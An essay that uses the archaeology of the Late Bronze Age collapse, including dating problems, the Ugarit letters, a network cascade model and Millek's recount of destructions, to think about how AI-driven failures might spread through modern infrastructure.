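# What the archaeology of collapse implies for AI-triggered cascading failure

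## What collapse means and how it is studied

In archaeology, collapse means the rapid loss of much of a society's political and economic organisation. Writers often compare the present with the end of the Late Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean, around 1200 BCE. A palace economy of that time needed tin, some of it from as far away as Afghanistan, to make bronze, and grain to feed officials, craftsmen and soldiers. A palace that lost both could not keep its workshops, army or tax collectors going for long. A modern city similarly depends on electricity, electronic payments and daily deliveries, and software controls all of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could interrupt that software, through a fault or in an attack. How much does the ancient case help us judge what would happen next?

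At the end of 2026, AI systems write and run software. Many work as agents that are given a goal and carry out long tasks with little supervision, using other programs and the internet. They also find security flaws in widely used programs, which helps both the people who repair those programs and the people who want to break into them.

Archaeologists and historians disagree about what happened in past collapses. Some think that failure spread from state to state through trade, food supply, migration and war. Others look for a long weakening inside each society, and still others think modern writers have exaggerated the size and suddenness of the great collapses. AI researchers also disagree about whether AI could cause a collapse at all and, if so, whether it would do so through one large shock or many small harms.

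### What counts as a collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the American anthropologist Tainter (1988) defined collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Rapid" means within a few decades, and "established" means the society had held its level of complexity, or been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations. The second condition rules out the short-lived Carolingian Empire. Tainter calls a slower or smaller loss weakness or decline.

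Complexity here is the number of specialised roles, institutions and levels of administration in a society, and the links between them. Tainter cites estimates of a few dozen distinct social roles among hunter-gatherers, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 occupations in modern European censuses. Complex societies also tend to contain smaller units, such as villages or formerly separate states, that may become independent again when the larger structure fails. The usual signs of collapse are therefore less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade, fewer monuments and smaller political territories.

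In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond defined collapse more broadly, as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity" over a considerable area and for an extended time. Tainter (2006) quotes this definition in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* and says that it gives priority to population. Read literally, the "and/or" means that either loss is enough.

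Whether an event counts as a collapse can depend on the test used. In 771 BCE northern invaders sacked the capital of the Western Zhou dynasty in China, and the king died in battle. The dynasty's later kings were figureheads, and regional states fought one another until the Qin reunified the country in 221 BCE. Tainter counts this as a collapse but mentions no great loss of population. Farmers had new rulers, the regional states grew powerful, and Confucius wrote in this period. A historian who looked first at population would hardly notice a collapse.

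Pitcairn and Henderson, two small, remote Pacific islands in Diamond's book, are the opposite case. Their settlements failed and no one was left, but Tainter refuses to call this collapse because the islands could never support anyone for long without outside supplies. It is clearer to use "collapse" only for a rapid, large loss of political and economic complexity, and to track population separately, since it may or may not fall at the same time.

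Diamond's wording has the advantage of requiring the loss to last. Tainter's definition limits how long the loss may take but not how soon the society may recover, which matters a good deal for a modern city. The archaeologist Stanley Casson, whom Tainter quotes, saw Istanbul in 1918 after the Turkish government had stopped functioning. After about three weeks of official neglect, electricity was intermittent, abandoned trams stood in the roads, no trains ran and the water was unsafe. A breakdown like this becomes a collapse only if the services and the institutions behind them stay lost.

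A deep recession is not enough to count as collapse either. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) compares collapse with the economist Robert Barro's test for a rare disaster, a fall of at least 15 per cent in a country's output per person over three to eight years. Some countries met that test during the world wars and the Great Depression without losing anywhere near as much complexity as collapsing pre-industrial societies did.

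### What the evidence consists of, and how closely it can date events

A layer of ash and fallen brick shows that a building burned, and the objects under it show what people were using at the time, but the layer rarely shows who or what started the fire. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, re-examined the sites that earlier scholars had listed as destroyed around 1200 BCE. At some of them, scholars had assumed a destruction because the site had a layer of about the right date. At others, the burning probably came from one room, or from the everyday use of a hearth. Millek also objects that excavators tend to blame war or earthquakes depending on their own theories, and overlook accidental fires and badly built walls.

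The burning of a palace may come at the end of a collapse rather than the beginning. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) reports that archaeologists now think the royal administration emptied Hattusa, the capital of the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, and left before the fire. Scholars had long believed that attackers destroyed the city.

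Pottery gives the order of events. Styles change, so broken pots place one layer before or after another, but assigning calendar dates to them takes other evidence. Imports often provide it. Greek pots found at Amarna, an Egyptian royal city of the mid-fourteenth century BCE, link a Greek style to the Egyptian calendar. Knapp and Manning (2016), in *Crisis in Context*, a long review of the evidence for the years around 1200 BCE, find that historical and radiocarbon dates agree well while such links are plentiful, from the fifteenth to the early twelfth century. After that, there are fewer links and the dates are less secure. Because collapse reduces trade, dating gets worse in the period that researchers studying collapse most need to date.

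Misclassified finds can also distort a chronology. At Assiros in northern Greece, radiocarbon dates appeared to push the last phases of the Greek Bronze Age back by 70 to 100 years. Knapp and Manning suspect that the pottery was assigned to the wrong phase, because features that specialists once thought typical of the later phase were already in use in the earlier one.

Radiocarbon measures the time since a plant or animal died. Seeds grow in a single season, so they date a fire more closely than charcoal, which may come from the heart of an old tree and be decades older than the fire. Even good samples give only a range of years. For the burning of Tell Tweini, a town on the Syrian coast, one team proposed 1194 to 1190 BCE. Knapp and Manning ran the same measurements through a model they considered more suitable and got 1182 to 1111 BCE, with a probability of about two in three. This range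 is about seventy years wide and excludes the dates the first team proposed.

Scribes often named a king and sometimes the year of the reign, which makes letters and inscriptions look more exact, but their calendar dates depend on an uncertain list of kings. Manning and colleagues give two possible dates, 1188 and 1177 BCE, for the inscription in which the pharaoh Ramesses III described the attacks of the "Sea Peoples", raiders who came by land and sea. Many letters are undated, as are three of the nine texts known to mention famine or grain shortage in Hittite lands.

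Climate records vary most of all:

- **Pollen in lake mud.** A core from the Sea of Galilee seemed to show a severe dry period from about 1250 to 1100 BCE. Only six radiocarbon dates support the whole sequence, and none falls close to 1200 BCE. Knapp and Manning recalculated the main dry signal and could place it only between 1450 and 1033 BCE, again with a probability of about two in three.
- **Stalagmites.** These grow in layers, and laboratories can date the layers from the decay of uranium. Finné, Holmgren and colleagues (2017), in *Late Bronze Age climate change and the destruction of the Mycenaean Palace*, took 24 such dates from one stalagmite off the coast of south-west Greece, with an average error of 26 years either way.
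- **Tree rings.** Trees in dry country grow narrow rings in dry years. Manning and colleagues measured juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa, and found three extremely dry years in a row, 1198 to 1196 BCE, with an error of three years either way. It was the only such run between about 1270 and 1135 BCE.

Sturt Manning co-wrote both the 2016 criticism and the tree-ring study, which meets the standard set in the criticism. Few other records meet it. Knapp and Manning knew of no climate record for the region in this period that consistently approached ten-year resolution.

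### Why most of the evidence comes from cities and elites

Palaces had stone walls, archives and imported luxuries, which survive and which excavators look for. Most people lived in villages and left much less behind. The written sources are also biased, because officials wrote them for rulers and had political reasons for what they included. Knapp and Manning give the example of Egyptian accounts of famine after the fall of the Old Kingdom, around 2100 BCE. Historians once read these accounts as plain description, but they may not be literal.

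A palace archive can leave out much of the society around it. The clay tablets from Pylos, in south-west Greece, record land, flax, wool and perfumed oil in detail. But according to Finné and colleagues, they also indicate that independent small farmers grew cereals outside the palace's control. When the palace burned, the record of those farmers stopped too, although they may have kept farming. The Hittite records likewise end with the Hittite administration. Archaeologists can therefore use the last tablet to date the end of a government, but not the end of the society it governed.

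Sharratt (2023) reviewed work on the aftermath of collapse, mainly in the Americas, and concluded that the evidence contradicts stories of whole peoples disappearing, but that overemphasizing continuity hides how varied and changeable life afterwards was. Middleton's (2024) survey, *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, found that apocalyptic accounts, and those that attribute collapse entirely to the environment, have become less acceptable in the field.

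### Three ways a network can fail

States that trade with one another form a network, and so do banks, power stations and computers. Systemic risk is the risk that a local disruption grows into the failure of a whole system. Researchers who study it distinguish three patterns.

**Contagion** is the spread of damage from one member of a network to others linked to it. When a bank defaults, for example, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some may default too.

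**Critical node loss** is the failure of one member that much of the network depends on, as when the loss of a transmission station blacks out a whole region.

**Synchronous failure** occurs when several crises happen together and make one another worse. In 2008, for example, a mortgage crash in the United States and a surge in oil prices combined in this way with years of loose financial regulation and rising debt.

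One event can fit more than one pattern. The loss of a major port may begin as critical node loss and continue as contagion if the towns it supplied start raiding their neighbours for food.

### Cascade or common cause

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure helps to cause the next. A common cause is one shock that makes many parts fail without any of them bringing down another. Suppose five cities burned within twenty years. If drought ruined the harvest in all five and each had its own revolt, the drought was a common cause. If drought ruined the harvest in only one, its hungry people attacked the second, and refugees from the second overwhelmed the third, that was a cascade. The ruins could look the same in either case.

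The same question comes up with software. A faulty update that stops thousands of firms at once is a common cause, while a power cut that stops the water pumps, and then the hospitals that need water, starts a cascade. The remedies differ. Using different software in different places protects against a shared fault, while reserves of power and water help stop a failure from spreading.

To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the order of events, because a failure cannot have caused another that came before it. Engineers can often reconstruct a blackout from logs that record each fault to a fraction of a second. An archaeologist with date ranges seventy years wide usually cannot say which of two neighbouring cities fell first.

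Imprecise dates can also make events seem to coincide when they did not. *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues, 2013) uses pollen from a salt lake in Cyprus to argue that a drought of some 300 years led to crop failure, famine and migration across the region. Knapp and Manning answer that the sediment core has only three radiocarbon dates and that the period after 1300 BCE is in effect undated. With that much uncertainty, the drought and the burning of cities could appear simultaneous even if they were generations apart. Knapp and Manning accept that the region probably became drier in these centuries. But people directly caused most of the destruction, so explaining it by drought requires evidence of how the drought led to their actions.

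Better dates can change the explanation of a collapse. At Pylos, the stalagmite shows a short dry spell around 1250 BCE, wetter conditions when the palace burned between about 1200 and 1180 BCE, and increasing dryness afterwards. If that order is right, drought did not directly trigger the fire. Finné and colleagues suggest that the earlier dry spell may have strained a farming system already near its limit, and that the later dryness made it harder to rebuild. The order is only probable, because the gap between the first dry spell and the fire is about twice the stalagmite's dating error, and the fire is dated from pottery.

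The drought is now dated more firmly than the Hittite collapse. The last known Hittite king, Suppiluliuma II, came to the throne around 1207 BCE, and the inscription of Ramesses III, from 1188 or 1177 BCE, lists the Hittites among the peoples already overrun. The three dry years fall between those dates, so drought is a credible contributor. Researchers still don't know whether the court left Hattusa before, during or after those years, or whether the empire's end helped cause its neighbours' collapse.

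## The view that past collapses spread from state to state

Some archaeologists think that the states of the eastern Mediterranean helped cause one another's collapse around 1200 BCE. Each had come to rely on its neighbours for metal, food and military help. When one failed, its partners lost supplies and protection, and some of them failed too.

The archaeologist Eric Cline is the best-known defender of this view. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, Cline (2024) argues that the political systems of the Hittites and of the Mycenaeans, who ruled Greece from palaces such as Pylos, ended completely, along with the civilisations around them. He is answering the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt, who once wrote that ancient states do not collapse in this sense.

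### What the states needed from one another

Bronze is about nine parts copper to one part tin. The copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Turkey or Central Asia, so making bronze weapons and tools required foreign trade. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 175 exchanges among 28 states and cities before the collapse, including trade, royal marriages, military aid and wars.

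A ship that sank off Uluburun in southern Turkey around 1300 BCE, for example, carried copper, tin, raw glass, grain, fruit, spices and perfume ingredients from at least seven states. Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the precipice* that states could trade their harvests as well as metals and luxuries. A kingdom with a poor harvest could buy grain elsewhere, so its population could grow beyond what its own fields would feed.

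Kings wrote to one another about these shipments. The letters from Amarna mention gold, tons of copper and costly dowries for princesses who married abroad. The kings called the goods gifts, but merchants who travelled with the royal envoys probably also did much ordinary trade.

Former enemies used the same links in a famine. History News Network's *Faced With Drought, the Pharaohs Tried (and Failed) to Adapt* recounts that a Hittite queen wrote to the pharaoh Ramesses II, "I have no grain in my lands", though Egypt and the Hittites had earlier been at war. Egypt also seems to have tried to grow more grain. *Egyptian imperial economy in Canaan*, by Finkelstein, Langgut and colleagues, finds that grain farming expanded in Canaan in the late thirteenth and twelfth centuries, probably in response to drier weather. Their evidence comes from animal bones and flint tools from the city of Megiddo,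 ancient cattle DNA, and pollen from the Sea of Galilee.

Traders could sometimes replace a lost supplier. *Isotope systematics and chemical composition of tin ingots from Mochlos (Crete)* presents chemical evidence that some tin in the eastern Mediterranean came from Europe, particularly Cornwall. It links the shift to European tin with the rise of the Mycenaeans around 1430 BCE and suggests that buyers looked west because the eastern routes had broken down. If so, the region had survived the loss of one tin route two centuries before the collapse.

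### What Ugarit's letters describe

Ugarit was a rich port on the Syrian coast and a vassal of the Hittite Empire. A fire ended hundreds of years of trade there, but letters of the city's kings and leading merchants survived. *Los ‘Pueblos del Mar’ y la caída del reino de Ugarit* (Torrecilla, 2025) reconstructs the city's last decades from these letters.

The king of Ugarit begged the pharaoh Merneptah for grain to save himself and his people. Merneptah sent gifts that included about 7,000 units of dried fish. He also boasted in an inscription at Karnak in Egypt of sending grain to keep the Hittite lands alive.

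These appeals date from decades before the city's destruction. Torrecilla dates Merneptah's reign to about 1223 to 1213 BCE and the destruction of Ugarit to about 1185, and adds that some letters mention the famine as already over. Food arrived, and this evidence suggests that the links between states at first helped Ugarit survive.

In the last letters, an official in Cyprus warned that twenty enemy ships had left his coast for an unknown destination. Ammurapi, the last king of Ugarit, told the king of Cyprus that raiders were burning Ugarit's towns and that he could not stop them. His troops and chariots were in Hittite territory, and his ships were off Lukka, in south-west Turkey, where the Hittites had asked him to send them.

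Soon the enemy had a base less than four kilometres from the city. Ammurapi asked for soldiers from the king of Carchemish, who governed Syria for the Hittites. One reply advised him to wall his towns and bring his own troops inside. Another, to the city's nobles, promised that help was coming and told them to hold out. If the reinforcements ever set off, they came too late. Attackers burned almost the whole city, and nobody resettled it for centuries.

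The letters from Ugarit are the clearest written evidence that a link between two states did harm. Ugarit owed the Hittites military service in return for protection, and that service took away its army and fleet when it needed them. However, the evidence comes mostly from Ugarit's king, Ammurapi, who was asking for help and so had reason to stress how defenceless he was. The letters also do not identify the attackers. Texts from Ugarit seem to mention four of the groups that Egyptian scribes listed among the Sea Peoples, but they never clearly describe them as the enemy. Members of one group apparently served the king of Ugarit as soldiers.

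### Three loops that could have spread the damage

Cline and others who hold this view blame three feedback loops, in which the results of each failure made its causes worse, rather than a single broken link.

Drought cut the harvest. Farmers who repaid loans in wheat or barley fell deeper into debt, and some lost their freedom, fled or rebelled. Rulers who were short of grain had more reason to fight their neighbours for it. War and the fall of cities then disrupted the transport of grain and metal, which made the shortage worse. In one letter that Torrecilla translates, the writer describes part of this process, complaining that raiders have sacked his town, burned the food on the threshing floors and ruined the vineyards.

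**Lost cities, piracy and migration.** When a city fell, its soldiers, craftsmen and labourers had to find another living. Some settled peacefully elsewhere, while others joined raiders who attacked ships and ports, damaging the trade that other cities depended on. As more cities fell, the raiders found more recruits. The archaeologist Michal Artzy has suggested that some of the Sea Peoples began as wandering seafarers who carried goods between kingdoms and turned to piracy in hard times.

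But the people of Lukka were already notorious for piracy in the fourteenth century BCE, when the trading system was flourishing. For the loop to work, raids must have increased as cities fell, but the surviving letters are too few and too poorly dated to show whether they did.

**Lost trade and state revenue.** Palaces depended on grain taxes and trade. As both shrank, rulers could support fewer soldiers, travel became more dangerous and trade shrank further. People who lost their work had another reason to migrate or turn to piracy, so this loop strengthened the previous one.

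Ugarit is hard to explain with the revenue loop, because its merchants were busy until shortly before the attack. Linkov and colleagues answer that a system can look normal while its foundations are weakening. That may be true, but it is hard to test for a weakness that leaves no trace until the collapse.

Together the loops amount to a synchronous failure. The researchers who proposed them admit they cannot show critical node loss, because they do not know the order in which the cities fell. They date the fall of Ugarit to about 1185 BCE and the fall of Troy to about 1180, but both dates are estimates, so the five-year gap is weak evidence of which fell first. Even at Megiddo, which has dozens of radiocarbon dates, the Bronze Age city could have ended at any time from about 1177 to 1130 BCE, or later.

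The same uncertainty affects the two most important losses, Ugarit and the Hittite Empire. Torrecilla thinks Ugarit probably fell first, because people there were still exchanging letters with Hittite officials near the end. The empire would then have lost its main Mediterranean port, whereas if the empire fell first, Ugarit would have lost its protector. A cascade is believable in either order, so its plausibility doesn't show which order is right or whether there was a cascade at all.

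### Drought in the Hittite heartland

The best-dated candidate for a trigger is the drought of about 1198 to 1196 BCE, seen in tree rings from Gordion. Manning and colleagues compared the rings with rainfall at a modern weather station 17 kilometres away to judge what the drought meant for farmers. Wheat needs about 300 millimetres of rain a year, and cereal harvests are likely to fail or nearly fail below 250 millimetres. From 1929 to 2009, rainfall at the station was below 300 millimetres in about 20 per cent of years and below 250 millimetres in 6.25 per cent.

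The team therefore treated the lowest 6.25 per cent of tree-growth values as a sign of probable harvest failure. All three years from 1198 to 1196 BCE fell in that group, and six to eight of the twelve years from 1198 to 1187 BCE were in the driest fifth of the record.

Carbon in the wood provided a second test. Trees close the pores in their leaves in dry weather, which raises the share of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, in their new wood. In samples from four of the Gordion trees, this share pointed to increasing dryness in the later thirteenth century and dry or very dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192 BCE.

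Farmers in such a climate expect bad years and usually store enough to survive one. Two or three failed harvests in a row are much more dangerous. The Hittite heartland was also far from the sea, and caravans could not bring in grain in bulk. Manning and colleagues add that there are hints in texts that ports such as Ugarit may have withheld grain. If those texts date from the drought years, a supply link that had relieved hunger in Merneptah's time failed about twenty years later.

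In Cyprus Mail's *Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire* (2023), Brita Lorentzen, one of the team, said that with almost no crops for three years, the state would probably have lost its tax base, many soldiers would have deserted and many people would have left in search of food. These steps closely match the loops, but Lorentzen inferred them from the weather. Manning and colleagues say they lack the evidence to establish direct causation.

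The tree rings also show an equally severe run of three dry years from 1494 to 1492 BCE, which the Hittite kingdom survived. This suggests that three failed harvests were not enough by themselves to destroy the state, though the evidence for the earlier run may be weaker because the record has its best coverage between about 1270 and 1135 BCE.

A drought across the whole region could have weakened many states at once, without a cascade. According to Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026), Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang used a climate model to reconstruct 8,000 years of Mediterranean climate. The region was slowly drying because of changes in the Earth's orbit, and the worst droughts came when several shorter natural cycles coincided on top of that trend.

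*Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience*, a paper on farming in northern Greece, describes a mixture of drought, cold and unpredictable seasons that differed from region to region. The palace at Pylos probably burned during a wetter spell. If states with adequate rain also fell, drought in their own fields cannot fully explain the collapses, and harm from neighbours becomes more likely. Manning and colleagues suggest that sharp differences between neighbouring areas may have encouraged migration and shifts in trade. Power told Discover, a science magazine, that exactly how the droughts affected these societies "remains unanswered".

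### A model of the Bronze Age network

Linkov and colleagues, including Cline, built a computer model to test whether links between states could have spread a collapse. The model has ten regions: Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittite Empire, Ugarit and western Anatolia, on the Aegean coast of modern Turkey.

The team drew one network of political ties, such as treaties and friendly relations, and another of trade. They scored each tie from 1 to 4, mainly from evidence in one of Cline's books, and kept only those that scored 3 or 4, which left 21 political links and 27 trade links. Ten regions can form 45 pairs, so strong trade links joined 60 per cent of them.

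A region in the model remains stable only if it meets two conditions:

- It has political links to at least two other stable regions.
- It keeps at least a third of its original commercial links, again with stable regions.

A region that fails in either the trade network or the alliance network also fails in the other. The reasoning is that a state without allies is open to attack, and a state without trade cannot afford an army or diplomacy. A region with five trading partners can lose three without failing, but it fails if it loses four.

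The researchers removed one, two, three or four regions at a time. After each removal they checked the rest, took out any region that no longer met the conditions, and repeated the check until nothing more failed. They measured the damage as

D = Nr / (N − Ni)

where N is the number of regions at the start, Ni is the number the researchers removed and Nr is the number that failed as a result. When they removed the Hittites alone, one more region failed, so D = 1 / (10 − 1), or about 11 per cent.

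Removing one of the ten regions did no further damage in eight cases out of ten. Of the 45 possible pairs, 27 also did no further damage when removed, and another 15 brought down only one or two of the eight remaining regions. The other three pairs were far more destructive.

| Regions removed | Regions left | Further failures | Damage (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hittites | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Egypt and Ugarit | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
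| Hittites and Egypt | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Hittites and Ugarit | 8 | 8 | 100% |

Linkov and colleagues consider the loss of the Hittites and Ugarit the most plausible historical scenario, since both did fall at around the same time. In the model, the collapse then proceeds in four steps:

1. Western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan lose too many political links and fail.
2. Mainland Greece and Crete lose too much of their trade and fail.
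3. Egypt, which began with eight commercial links, is left with two. That is 25 per cent, below the required third, so Egypt fails.
4. Assyria and Babylonia fail last.

The team thinks this order gives the model some support, because Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia survived the real crisis better than most. Torrecilla goes further, writing that the model demonstrates that the joint fall of the Hittites and Ugarit necessarily broke up the whole international system. But the breakup was necessary only under the model's rules, some of which are open to question.

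### How far to trust the model

The political rule is the weakest part. When Linkov and colleagues required each kingdom to have one ally to survive, they found the network too robust. When they required three, it collapsed before they had removed anything. They settled on two because only that number gave an interesting result. This is a reasonable way to explore how a network behaves, but it means they chose a setting at which collapse was possible. They offer no historical evidence that a Bronze Age kingdom needed two allies to survive.

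For trade, the team tested thresholds of a third, a half and two-thirds, got similar results and used the lowest. They report no test below a third. Egypt failed with a quarter of its links left, so with a threshold of one quarter it would have passed the trade test at that step, and the collapse might have stopped there.

The last collapses in the sequence also follow more from the model's rules than from history. Once Egypt fails, only Assyria and Babylonia are left. Each needs two stable allies and can have only one, so both must fail, however strong they are. No group of fewer than three regions can survive in this model.

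The team's choice between scenarios is also a problem. They reject the joint fall of the Hittites and Egypt because Egypt did not totally collapse, yet Egypt also fails in the scenario they prefer. They could reply that Egypt has to fall at the start of the rejected scenario to set off the other collapses, but falls late in the preferred one, when a real government might have had time to adapt. In that case, the model overstates the damage. If Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia survived and every other region collapsed, five of the eight remaining regions would have failed, which is 62.5 per cent rather than the model's 100.

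The paper is also inconsistent about mainland Greece. It first gives Greece as an example of a region whose removal does no harm, then names Greece and the Hittites as the two whose removal brings down one more region. The second statement is probably correct. Under the three-ally rule, the network could collapse with no region removed only if some region had just two allies. Under the two-ally rule, that region fails if it loses either one. Only two single removals do any harm, so the regions removed must be its two allies. Western Anatolia would fit well as the region that fails, because it lies between Greece and the Hittites.

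Several things that matter to the cascade view are missing from the model:

- **The kind of goods.** The team considered making a region fail when it lost something irreplaceable, but they did not have enough data. A strong trade in pottery therefore counts as much as a strong trade in tin.
- **Time.** The Hittites and Ugarit disappear at the same moment. If they really fell ten years apart, their partners may have been able to find new suppliers in between.
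- **Hostile contact.** The political links are friendly ones, so the model cannot show raiders or refugees moving from one region to the next.
- **The first two failures.** Ugarit was a Hittite vassal, and the same drought or the same raiders may have struck both. The model begins after both have gone and cannot explain why they fell.

The model also fits poorly with Torrecilla's suggestion that the cascade may have started among the less connected states, perhaps in Mycenaean Greece, and moved east with migrants. In the model, losing Greece alone brings down at most one other region.

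The most useful result holds despite these objections because it does not depend on the history being right. A network can withstand the loss of almost any one member, and of most pairs, and still collapse completely when it loses a particular pair. Someone who tested this network by removing one region at a time would have concluded that it was safe.

### What supporters of this view recommend today

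Galaitsi and colleagues, who include most of the model's main authors, apply this result to the present. They argue that trade let Bronze Age societies exceed their carrying capacity, the population and activity that their land and resources could support. When the climate became drier, that capacity fell and the same trade links spread the shortages. They think modern societies are also pressing against environmental limits, and that modern networks may already contain unnoticed weak points.

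The earlier paper by Linkov and colleagues gives some modern parallels. Many countries now depend on scarce oil, lithium and phosphorus, as states once depended on tin. A single blocked trade route can disrupt business around the world, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 hurt distant countries that bought Ukrainian wheat. The paper also lists dependence on computer networks as a way for disruption to spread.

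Galaitsi and colleagues recommend mapping such dependencies, simulating what would happen if several failed together, and strengthening the weak points before a crisis. This advice is sensible even if the Bronze Age did not end in a cascade. Their claim about carrying capacity is less well supported, because they do not estimate how many people the land could feed in any of the ancient states.

The researchers also warn that disrupting as few as two members could bring down a whole system. Whether that is true of a modern network depends on how much each part can lose before it stops working. The researchers had to assume a figure for the Bronze Age, but today a hospital can measure how long it runs without mains power, and a city can count how many days of food its shops and warehouses hold.

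## The view that the great collapses have been exaggerated

The cascade view depends on many states and cities having fallen within a short time, which sceptics doubt. They think much of what writers call collapse was slow, affected only some places, or replaced one kind of government with another while most people carried on. They also think some collapses never happened, and that modern scholars came to believe in them by repeating one another's mistakes.

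### How many cities burned around 1200 BCE

Accounts of the end of the Bronze Age often include a map of burned cities from Greece to southern Canaan. Millek checked the evidence for 153 destructions that scholars had placed at about 1200 BCE, and rejected 94 of them, or 61 per cent. The reasons fall into three groups:

- **Wrong date (33 cases).** Something usually did burn or fall, but at another time. Hazor, in Canaan, lost several buildings around 1250 BCE. The last palace at Knossos in Crete fell in the fourteenth century BCE, and the citadel of Koukounaries, on the island of Paros, around 1150 BCE.
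- **Assumed destruction (35 cases).** Scholars inferred a disaster from very little. At Athens, the supposed ruins of houses were rubbish that people had dumped on a staircase. At Tell Tweini, the Syrian town whose burning two teams had tried to date, some floors had layers of ash, but people abandoned most of the buildings unburnt.
- **False citation (26 cases).** Later writers cited a destruction that the excavations do not support. One scholar listed the Syrian cities of Qatna and Kadesh as destroyed without giving evidence, and the historian Robert Drews repeated and popularised the claim. Excavators at Carchemish, the seat of Hittite power in Syria, have found no destruction from this time either.

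Millek accepted any destruction between 1225 and 1175 BCE. Fifty years is ample for a single disaster but short for a slow cascade. At least a dozen of the 33 "misdated" destructions happened later in the twelfth century BCE, including those that burned or ruined all of Lachish and Azekah, in southern Canaan, around 1130. Earthquakes explain two of the dozen. The others could belong to a longer chain of failures, although nobody has shown that they do.

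The cut-off dates also require more precision than is possible at many sites. Millek (2018) warned in *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant* that dates based on pottery and other objects generally have a margin of error of 50 years or more. Some sites just outside the limits may therefore belong inside them, and some just inside may belong outside. The finding that citations were false is much firmer, because it depends on what excavators reported rather than on dates.

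Millek's appendix sorts the remaining 59 destructions by how much of each site they affected:

| Region | Whole site | Several buildings | One building | Partial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Greece | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Crete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Anatolia (modern Turkey) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Cyprus | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Northern Levant | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Southern Levant | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
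| Total | 8 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 59 |

Only eight destructions affected a whole site, and in about half of the partial cases Millek is unsure whether there was a destruction at all. War is the likely or possible cause of ten of the 59 destructions, and Millek gives no cause for 36. Ugarit is one of the clearest cases of war, with dozens of weapons scattered through its streets and open spaces. At Midea, a Greek citadel, excavators found about fifty weapons, mostly arrowheads.

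Some fires were selective. At Emar, on the Euphrates, the monumental buildings burned, but the houses did not, even those touching a burnt temple. At Dimini in Greece, only one large building burned, after people had emptied it. These fires look more like attacks on rulers, or the deliberate closing of a building, than the sack of a town.

However, the number of burned buildings does not measure how many states fell. Egypt kept a garrison at Tel Mor, on the coast of Canaan, through three destructions. Two of them probably had natural causes, since the builders had followed Egyptian custom and set mud-brick walls on sand. The Egyptians rebuilt each time, and in the last phase 12 per cent of the pottery was still made locally in Egyptian style. They left Ashkelon without any destruction there. Of the four sites Millek studied closely, Aphek is the only one where an attack probably ended their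 presence. Millek concludes that Egypt withdrew from the region gradually because of political turmoil at home.

Millek shows that the destruction was much less widespread than the maps suggest, but not that the states survived. A city may have lost its government without leaving a burnt layer, or recovered within a few years of burning.

### The palaces of Greece fell at different times

The Mycenaean palaces are part of the same supposed wave of destruction. In *Synchronizing the Destructions of the Mycenaean Palaces*, Jung and Kardamaki (2022) brought together specialists who compared pottery and buildings from several palaces to work out the order in which they fell. The palace at Ayios Vasileios, in southern Greece, burned around the middle of the thirteenth century BCE and never functioned as a palace again. Iklaina, a large centre near Pylos, suffered destruction at about the same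 time.

Mycenae and Tiryns lost their palaces near the end of the pottery phase that closed around 1190 or 1180 BCE. Thebes probably lost its palace slightly later. The palace at Pylos burned in the next phase, which ended around 1150 BCE. The contributors disagree over whether Thebes and Pylos fell together. Their evidence is better for the order of events than for calendar dates, but it shows that the palaces did not all burn at once.

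A cascade should leave gaps between the destruction of one palace and the next, because damage takes time to pass from one state to another through lost trade, migration or war. If every palace had burned in the same year, an earthquake or some other common cause would be a better explanation.

The length of the gaps matters, though, because a palace that lost a trading partner around 1250 BCE had decades to find another. The earliest losses may even have helped Pylos. The chapter on Pylos suggests that it may have been the only palace centre left in the southern Peloponnese after Ayios Vasileios had burned and Iklaina had been either destroyed or taken over. If so, Pylos lost rivals and probably gained land, and its palace stood for roughly another half-century or more. In a cascade, each loss should make the next more likely, but these losses may have made the fall of Pylos less likely.

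Unconnected wars and revolts would also leave staggered dates. To establish a cascade, archaeologists need evidence that one collapse led to another, such as signs that refugees from one fallen palace arrived at the next, or that supplies stopped when a trading partner fell.

Even after the reassessment, the most important losses remain: the Hittite state ended, Ugarit burned, and the palace governments of Greece disappeared. A review of the volume on the palaces, also titled *Synchronizing the destructions of the Mycenaean palaces* (2024), still treats their destruction as a key turning point in Greek history. The network model of Linkov and colleagues started from the loss of the Hittites and Ugarit, which Millek does not dispute. The claim that nearly everything else fell with them has become doubtful.

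### Collapse or transformation

The wider argument is about what to call such changes. McAnany and Yoffee (2010), in *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience*, find that collapse, meaning the end of a social order and its people, has been rare. Governments may fall quickly, but family structures and beliefs usually change more slowly. McAnany and Yoffee prefer to study resilience, which they define as a system's ability to absorb a disturbance and keep its basic functions and structure.

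Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Collapse*, keep the word but set four conditions for using it:

1. The society loses its identity as a system, because its main social groups, institutions and economic relationships disappear.
2. The change takes years or decades, not centuries.
3. The consequences outlast the old ways of working and cannot be reversed.
4. The society loses much of its "capital", which includes population, trade, knowledge and government.

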